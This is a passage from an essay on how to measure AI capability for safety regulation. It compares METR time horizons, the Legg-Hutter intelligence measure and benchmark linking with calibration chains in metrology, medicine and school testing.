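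METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. It considers the new set better and accepts that it now measures a slightly different quantity. That is a reasonable trade, and readers can tell from the version number that the two sets of figures shouldn't be mixed. However, METR re-measured only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. Although an hour is the same in both versions, the list of tasks is still an artefact standard.

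The analysis can also change the figures. In March, METR (2026) described how correcting a mistake in its statistical model had reduced its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent, with less effect on older ones.

### When the tasks run out

The newest models are the hardest to measure. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours in February 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do most of the tasks, so the estimate of its limit depended on only a few long ones. People had completed timed attempts at only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, and METR had estimated the times for the rest. By May, METR was warning that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable.

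It has since added much longer tasks. The full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), continues "and are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

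At that rate the horizon will reach about ten working weeks by late 2027. Timing four people on a single task of that length would take 1,600 hours of paid work, even if they all succeeded. METR will have to estimate more of its times, and an estimate is much weaker than a measurement. METR (2026) also points out that people usually work together on projects lasting months, while its own tasks are self-contained. It is unclear what a horizon of three years would mean.

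### Is a longer task a harder one?

An hour of human work could serve the same role as the Planck constant only if something explained why tasks that take people longer are harder for machines. Longer tasks are often no harder for machines. Copying out ten thousand addresses would take a person days and a computer less than a second. METR excludes tasks like this, which people could easily split into independent pieces. It counts solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems, for instance, as doing a one-hour task a thousand times.

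Among the tasks that remain, human time is a fairly good but uneven guide to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for 26 AI models and compared this with the human times. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and have the same height on METR's chart.

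The link also varies with the type of work. METR found that horizons in other fields grew at similar rates but differed greatly in length, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Its November update included tasks that require judgement, such as designing a new AI evaluation. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful but rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI likewise reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

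Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that at an 80 per cent success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the difference may come from the extrapolation, since METR had not measured those models directly. But a regulator who required safeguards at "a horizon of 40 hours" would also have to name the tasks.

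### A formula for intelligence

Mathematics does not depend on engineers or on lists of tasks. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a definition that covers every task a computer could describe:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

Υ(π), pronounced "upsilon of pi", is the intelligence of an agent π, which is anything that chooses actions. Each μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, that responds to the agent's actions and gives rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces the environment. Σ means we add the results over all environments a computer could produce.

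The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. An environment with a 3-bit program has a weight of 1/8, and one with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the focus on decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

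Another problem with the formula is that no program can calculate K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the measure is computable only in the limit, which makes it difficult to turn into a usable test. They approximated it by running agents in environments generated from random short programs.

To do that, they had to choose a programming language, and the formula requires the same choice. A program's length depends on the language, or more precisely on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs it. A maze might take 3 bits on one machine and 10 on another. Suppose there were only two environments, a maze and an auction. Agent A earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 in the auction, while agent B earns 0.5 and 1.0:

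| | Maze program | Auction program | Υ of agent A | Υ of agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 3 bits | 10 bits | 0.113 | 0.063 |
| Second machine | 10 bits | 3 bits | 0.013 | 0.125 |

A is the more intelligent agent on the first machine and B on the second, although both behave exactly as before.

Mathematicians often ignore this choice, because one machine can run another's programs using a translator of fixed length. If the translator is 100 bits long, K differs between the two machines by at most about 100 bits, which hardly matters for a program of a billion bits. But Legg and Hutter's formula gives most of its weight to very short programs, and 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

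AIXI is a theoretical agent with the highest possible intelligence by Legg and Hutter's definition. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that scoring AIXI with a different reference machine can bring its score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. They also proved that any agent a computer can run, however stupid, can score arbitrarily close to the highest possible on some machine.

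For example, one could build a machine on which the shortest program produces a world that rewards an agent for saying "yes" and never rewards it again after any other answer. If this world gets nearly all the weight, a program that answers "yes" to everything gets nearly full marks.

One response is to look for a natural reference machine, but nobody has found one that everyone accepts. Another is to fix part of the scale by convention. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes a way to choose the weights so that an agent acting at random always scores exactly 1/2. This gives the scale a fixed point, but the ranking of agents that do better than chance could still depend on the choice of machine.

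People could agree on one reference machine. Its description would fit on a few pages and never wear out, so it would be a far better artefact than a metal cylinder or a hosted model. But the choice of machine can reverse the order of two agents, whereas the committee's choice of a number for the kilogram's constant could not change which of two objects was heavier. Also, no tested theory connects a high score in millions of tiny random worlds with the ability to help an amateur through difficult laboratory work, for example.

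### One quantity or many?

All three candidates are hard to link to capability, perhaps because capability is not one quantity. An object has a single mass, so if a cylinder is heavier than a bag of flour on a Kibble balance, it is also heavier on a grocer's scale, within the two instruments' errors.

AI models are less consistent. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than a single capability number predicted, and several did worse on one that uses images. A high rank on an index also doesn't guarantee good results elsewhere. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two in the title, which rank highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

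*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes a related objection, that no existing capability scale has equal steps. A rise of one degree Celsius is always the same rise in temperature, but a rise from 40 to 50 per cent on a benchmark might be a bigger or smaller improvement than one from 80 to 90. We can therefore say that one model is better than another, but not how much better. This is less of a problem for a simple threshold, which only requires ranking models correctly, but it is a serious problem for a rule about the speed of progress, like Anthropic's threshold for compressing two years of progress into one.

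The case for a single number is that abilities tend to be correlated. A model that does well on mathematics usually does well on coding, so one number per model can predict many scores reasonably well. That makes the number worth keeping despite some exceptions, but safety decisions may depend on those exceptions. A regulator worried about biological weapons should care about a model's skill in biology, whatever its average score.

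### Who chooses the quantity?

Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, object to calling evaluations standards. They use "standard" to mean a document that sets out an agreed way of doing something, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization, rather than a unit of measurement. They argue that people in other industries first agree on a standard and then use evaluations to check whether a product meets it, whereas in AI the evaluations come first and take the place of the agreement.

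Abdu and Jacobs think this benefits AI companies. Standards have authority because experts in the relevant field draft them and the affected groups have a say. A company can publish its own test for child safety or election misinformation without involving either group, and still borrow that authority by using the language of standards. Since nobody has agreed on which tests matter, it can also choose tests that suit it. As an example, they cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who told a US Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was in its infancy compared with the testing of cars and aeroplanes, and asked for more funding for measurement. In their view, this comparison makes AI companies' technical expertise central and helps to delay regulation.

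That reading of Amodei's testimony is debatable, because someone who sincerely wanted regulation to work might have said the same thing. But the broader point also applies to units of measurement, because each candidate constant involves a decision about what matters. METR's tasks are mostly about software, so we will learn little about fraud or manipulation from a horizon based on them. Choosing a reference machine would mean deciding which worlds deserve the most weight. Even with a perfect constant, someone would still have to decide where to set the threshold.

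The kilogram's redefinition avoided such arguments because the new unit was the same size as the old one, so no buyer or seller gained or lost by it. A change in an AI scale, however, can free one company from safety tests and impose them on another. Abdu and Jacobs want to keep evaluations, but they want policymakers to settle the goals first, with experts in each kind of harm and members of the public involved. Better measurement would make that process more useful but can't replace it.

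### Thermometers before thermodynamics

People can build a useful scale without a constant, or even a good theory. Anders Celsius proposed his temperature scale in 1742, about a century before physicists worked out the modern theory of heat. Doctors, brewers and sailors used thermometers long before 2019, when the kelvin was first tied to a fixed constant.

Early thermometers had some of the same faults as AI benchmarks. Mercury and alcohol thermometers set to agree at the freezing and boiling points of water differed by several degrees in between, and no one could tell which one's degrees marked equal steps in temperature. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested which type of thermometer agreed best with others of its own type, which he could do without knowing the true temperature. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed, while air thermometers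 agreed much more closely.

AI evaluators could borrow this approach, and the comparisons of old and new test sets already resemble it. But Regnault had two advantages. Anyone could reproduce his fixed points with clean ice and boiling water, whereas OpenAI is about to remove GPT-5 from its service. Different thermometers also nearly always gave the same order when used to compare which of two things was hotter. A water thermometer would get the order wrong between 0 and 4 degrees, where water shrinks as it warms, but people could tell that water was the exception because all the other thermometers gave the opposite order. When Claude models do better than predicted on a coding test and worse on a test with images, it is much harder to tell whether one test is faulty or the two measure different things.

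## How do fields without a constant keep a scale steady?

Early thermometer makers could at least reproduce their fixed points, and so can the oil industry when it rates petrol. A petrol's octane number describes how well it resists knocking, which happens when some of the fuel in an engine's cylinder explodes before the flame reaches it. Technicians run the petrol in a test engine with adjustable compression, then look for a mixture of two pure chemicals, isooctane and heptane, that knocks just as readily. If that mixture is 95 per cent isooctane by volume, the petrol's octane number is 95.

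The octane scale depends on the test engine but not on a stored sample, since any good chemical company can make pure isooctane. The "research" test runs the engine at 600 revolutions a minute and the "motor" test at 900 with a hotter mixture, and a petrol that scores 95 on the research test may score only 85 on the motor test. Isooctane and heptane have the same values on both tests by definition, but petrol also contains other kinds of chemical, which respond differently to heat and speed. Some fuels resist knocking better than pure isooctane, so the industry had to extend the scale above 100 by adding a lead compound to the isooctane. Cars have changed a lot since engineers designed the test engine around 1930, so the octane number could stay reproducible while predicting less about a modern car.

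### A unit in an ampoule

Many biological substances are too complicated for a recipe like this. Around 1900, French producers used horses to make an effective diphtheria antitoxin, but an English version didn't work because the serum was too weak. *International Biological Reference Preparations for Epidemic Infectious Diseases* recounts how this led Paul Ehrlich to propose a standard antitoxin that producers could compare each new batch against.

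The World Health Organization (WHO) now maintains hundreds of such standards. According to NIBSC, the British institute that supplies over 95 per cent of them, WHO assigns the first batch of a substance an arbitrary number of international units. When stocks run low, laboratories in several countries compare a new batch with the old one, and WHO gives it a value that keeps the unit as close as possible to its previous size. The new batch then defines the unit, so WHO attaches no uncertainty to its value, just as the IPK's mass was exactly one kilogram by definition.

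Two chains of standards for the same substance can drift apart. The United States Pharmacopeia, which sets American drug standards, used to have its own unit for heparin, a blood thinner. In 2009 it matched this unit to WHO's, a change that made heparin products about 10 per cent weaker, according to Health Canada. The recommended doses on the label did not change. FDA (2010) considered the difference unlikely to matter for most patients, because responses to heparin vary widely and doctors adjust the dose anyway. It still recommended considering closer monitoring in cases such as heart surgery. Manufacturers marked the new lots, usually with an N, so that hospitals could keep them separate from the old ones.

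### Six generations of thromboplastin

Thromboplastin is a reagent that makes blood plasma clot. Laboratories use it to check the dose of warfarin and similar drugs. Because clotting times vary with the reagent, they convert each time into an international normalized ratio (INR):

INR = (patient's clotting time / normal clotting time)^ISI.

Most patients on warfarin or similar anticoagulants should have an international normalised ratio (INR) between 2 and 3. The INR is calculated from the patient's clotting time and the international sensitivity index (ISI) of the thromboplastin reagent used in the test. In 1976, WHO set the ISI of its first thromboplastin standard at 1.0 by definition, and it has derived every later value by comparison.

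For years WHO kept a human and a rabbit standard, compared each replacement with both, and averaged the results. *Defining a metrologically traceable and sustainable calibration hierarchy of international normalized ratio* (van den Besselaar, Stavelin and colleagues, 2024) describes how this caused drift. The fifth human standard had an ISI of 1.09 when compared with its human predecessor and 1.14 when compared with the rabbit standard. WHO assigned it 1.11, so its value included part of the disagreement between the two comparisons. After the changeover, INRs from one commercial reagent shifted by 4.3 per cent, although van den Besselaar and colleagues consider the changes in routine results too small to matter clinically.

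van der Helm, van Rijn and colleagues (2026), in *International collaborative study for the calibration of a proposed World Health Organization International Standard*, report how laboratories calibrated the sixth. Eight trained operators in four laboratories tilted test tubes by hand and timed the clotting of fresh plasma from patients and healthy people. This time they compared the new batch only with the human standard. Their values ranged from 1.04 to 1.12, with a mean of 1.08 and a 95 per cent interval from 1.05 to 1.11.

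That interval was calculated as if the old standard's ISI were exactly 1.11. If WHO had assigned it 1.09 instead, the same measurements would have given the new standard an ISI of about 1.06. A decision in one round therefore affects the next without being included in the published uncertainty.

The operators also tested four samples of freeze-dried plasma, which is more convenient than fresh plasma because it keeps. If they had used these samples for the calibration, the ISI would have been 1.24, about 15 per cent too high, and a patient whose INR should be 2.5 would have got a result of about 2.9. The freeze-dried plasma had responded differently from fresh plasma to the change of reagent. Laboratory scientists would say the samples were not "commutable", meaning that they did not behave like patients' samples when the method changed.

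To limit drift, van den Besselaar and colleagues propose that laboratories use one primary standard only to calibrate secondary standards, which would then calibrate commercial products. The new batch has about 23,000 ampoules and should last at least 20 years.

### Losing track of a virus

*Accuracy of quantitative HIV-1 RNA test methods at 1000 copies/mL* (Lelie and van Drimmelen, 2020) reports signs of a much larger shift in WHO's standards for measuring HIV in blood. The study compared three successive standards with a frozen sample that laboratories had used since 1995. One international unit corresponded to 0.41 copies of the virus's genetic material on the second standard and 0.25 on the fourth, a fall of 39 per cent.

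The evidence is limited because this was one experiment with one commercial test, the uncertainty intervals overlapped, and the two researchers own a company that sells reference samples. But they found a similar pattern in WHO's data, where the fall ranged from 11 to 37 per cent depending on the test. They attribute the drift partly to a change from untreated to heat-treated virus and partly to WHO's practice of comparing each new standard only with the one before it.

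In many countries, doctors use a threshold of 1,000 copies per millilitre to decide whether a patient's HIV treatment is failing. Lelie and van Drimmelen found that commercial tests disagreed by up to a factor of 2.5 at this level, and suggested treating results from 500 to 2,000 as uncertain.

### The reading scores of 1986

School testers can't reuse the same exam for ever, so they put some old questions in each new one and use these to link the scores. A common model, which Briggs explains in a teaching guide, is a simpler form of the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index:

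ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty,

where p is a pupil's chance of answering a question correctly. Here too the zero is arbitrary, so two exams analysed separately may have different zeros. The shared questions show how far apart the zeros are. Here is an invented example:

| Shared question | Difficulty in old exam | Difficulty in new exam | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | −0.9 | 0.4 |
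| B | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The average difference is 0.4, so an ability of 1.0 on the new exam's scale corresponds to 1.4 on the old one. The three differences vary a little, which gives the link a standard uncertainty of about 0.06. This assumes that the shared questions are as hard in the new exam as they were in the old one.

In 1986 that assumption caused trouble for the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American pupils. According to *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988), the results seemed to show that reading had become much worse since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds but slightly better among 13-year-olds. This was apparently the first such anomaly in NAEP's 18 years and delayed the results by at least four months, according to *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman,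 1988).

Several parts of NAEP had changed at once. *The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) lists a new definition of the eligible ages and a move from testing at three points in the school year to testing only in spring. The order of the questions and the material around them in the booklets had also changed. A panel of experts concluded that changes to the test had caused the drop in scores, but Jeanne Chall, a professor of education at Harvard, argued that the decline was real (*NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*, Education Week, 1988).

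She may have been partly right. After the 1988 assessment, Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (*The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*, 1990) concluded that reading had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and then recovered. They thought the rest of the drop probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context, but admitted they did not fully understand the results. Education Week (1990) quotes the rule they drew from this: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." They also recommended that new questions appear in two consecutive assessments before being used to measure long-term trends.

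Following the rule strictly would mean ignoring changes in what schools teach. Zwick (1992) calls this a basic dilemma for NAEP. For decades NAEP ran a long-term test, which allowed comparisons back to the early 1970s, and a newer main test. The two tests use different scales, and the National Assessment Governing Board notes that their trends do not quite match.

### Replacing an AI test

AI evaluators can't follow the rule strictly either, because their tests saturate within a few years. But they can run the old and new tests side by side before switching. Suppose a regulator requires safeguards for any model that scores at least 60 per cent on an old test and wants to move this threshold to a new one. It runs the same eight models on both tests, keeping the old test's original prompts, software and time limits so that the old questions don't become easier or harder by accident. All the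 figures in this example are invented:

| Model | Old test (%) | New test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 22 |
| B | 35 | 20 |
| C | 40 | 29 |
| D | 45 | 33 |
| E | 50 | 39 |
| F | 55 | 37 |
| G | 60 | 42 |
| H | 65 | 50 |

The best straight line through these points is

new score = 0.8 × old score − 4,

so 60 per cent on the old test corresponds to 44 per cent on the new one. The models' scores typically lie about 2.8 points from the line. With only eight models the line itself is uncertain, and its standard uncertainty at an old score of 60 is

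2.8 × √(1/8 + (60 − 47.5)²/1,050) ≈ 1.5 points.

Here 47.5 is the average old score, and 1,050 is the sum of the squared distances of the old scores from that average. This simple fit treats the old scores as exact. If both tests are noisy, it is better to use the thromboplastin laboratories' method, which measures each point's distance at right angles to the line.

The regulator must now decide how to account for the standard uncertainty of 1.5 points. With a threshold of 44, model G would no longer need safeguards, although it reached the old threshold. If missing a dangerous model is worse than burdening a harmless one, the regulator could lower the threshold by two standard uncertainties, to 41. Models G and H would then need safeguards, as before, and the other six would not.

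The new threshold should also have a trial period. Following the NAEP report's recommendation, the regulator could publish scores on both tests for two rounds of new models before switching.

### After nine replacements

An error of 1.5 points on the new test is equivalent to about 1.9 points on the old one, because the slope of the line is 0.8. Suppose every later replacement adds a standard uncertainty of about 2 points, measured on the original scale. If the errors are independent, their total after n replacements is 2√n. But if every replacement also sets the threshold one point too low, that error grows in proportion to n:

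| Replacements | Uncertainty from independent errors (points) | Error from a repeated one-point bias (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 |

Such a bias could arise if the old test has always leaked by the time someone replaces it. The models' old scores would be too high, so an old score of 60 would match too low a score on the new test. This error is on the cautious side, but after nine replacements the threshold would cover many models the regulator never meant to include. If the uncertainty were stated afresh as only 2 points at each replacement, nobody would notice the bias building up.

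Comparing every new test directly with the first would avoid the build-up, much as the primary thromboplastin standard is meant to do. With AI, this works only for a while. Models good enough to get a useful score on the ninth test would probably get nearly everything right on the first, and models from the time of the first test would fail nearly everything on the ninth.

A practical compromise is to link each test to the previous two. Suppose the third test's threshold is 40 when the regulator links it to the first test through the second, but 45 when it links them directly. If the uncertainty on that difference is 2 points, at least one of the links is probably wrong. The regulator would need some models it can still run years later, so downloadable ones would be safest.

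### When new models break the link

Like the freeze-dried plasma, an AI model can respond unusually to a change of test. Suppose a developer releases model J, which specialises in biology. It scores 68 per cent on the old test, which has many biology questions, but only 39 per cent on the new one, which has few. Model J would have reached the old threshold, but it falls short of even the cautious new threshold of 41 per cent.

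Testing more models of the old kind wouldn't solve this. With 80 similar models instead of eight, the uncertainty of the line would fall from 1.5 points to about 0.5, but the regulator would still miss model J and would be more confident in the wrong result.

The thromboplastin laboratories have a check for this problem. They use the fresh samples to calculate a range that should contain 95 per cent of ordinary results, and they consider a reference sample non-commutable if it falls outside that range. For an AI model that scored 68 on the old test, the same calculation predicts a score between about 42 and 59 on the new one. Model J's 39 is outside this range, so the regulator would know not to rely on the converted threshold. But the check requires running J on both tests, and it becomes useless when every new model scores 98 per cent on the old one.

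Before adopting a link, the regulator can also leave out one developer's models, fit the line to the others and see how well it predicts the omitted models' scores. Ho and colleagues found that Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, the image benchmark where several Claude models did worse. If a regulator used only Claude models to move a threshold from a coding test to GeoBench, the new threshold would probably be too low for Gemini.

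The link is also weaker at the top of the scale, where safety thresholds are likely to be. If the old threshold had been 80 per cent, higher than any of the eight models scored, the uncertainty would have doubled to 3 points, even assuming the line stayed straight. Ho and colleagues think their own method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models do well on them yet. Their data also covers only about a fifth of the possible combinations, with 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

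If the link fails, the regulator has to go back to what the threshold was for. For example, it could test directly whether model J helps amateurs do dangerous laboratory work and use the result to choose a new threshold.

### Should revisions be small?

The committee responsible for the kilogram can limit each change in its consensus value to 5 micrograms, to avoid sudden jumps. A similar limit might appeal to AI companies, which could then plan for a threshold that moves by, say, at most 2 points a year. It would also stop small random errors from repeatedly changing whether the rules apply to a model.

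But a limit would delay urgent corrections. Suppose the regulator sets the new threshold at 44, then tests more models and finds that it should have been 38. At 2 points a year, the correction would take three years, and until then some models that should have safeguards would be released without them. Those models could do damage that a later revision of the threshold wouldn't undo, whereas an error of a few micrograms in the kilogram harms almost nobody.

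The regulator could limit only the changes that loosen the rule, lowering the threshold as soon as the evidence called for it but raising it by no more than one point a year. The rule would then usually be somewhat too strict. If the yearly estimates alternated between 42 and 46 because of random error, the threshold would alternate between 42 and 43, below the average estimate of 44. That seems reasonable if safeguards are cheap, but less so if they keep a useful model off the market.

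No limit should apply when the regulator learns something new about the danger itself. If experiments show that models scoring 50 on the old test can already help amateurs make a weapon, the threshold should fall at once to the equivalent of that score. The change to American heparin is a better precedent for this than the kilogram, because the whole 10 per cent change came in one step, with a public warning and a mark on the new lots. An AI regulator could likewise label every threshold with the version of the test it applies to, so that nobody compares a score from one version with a threshold from another.
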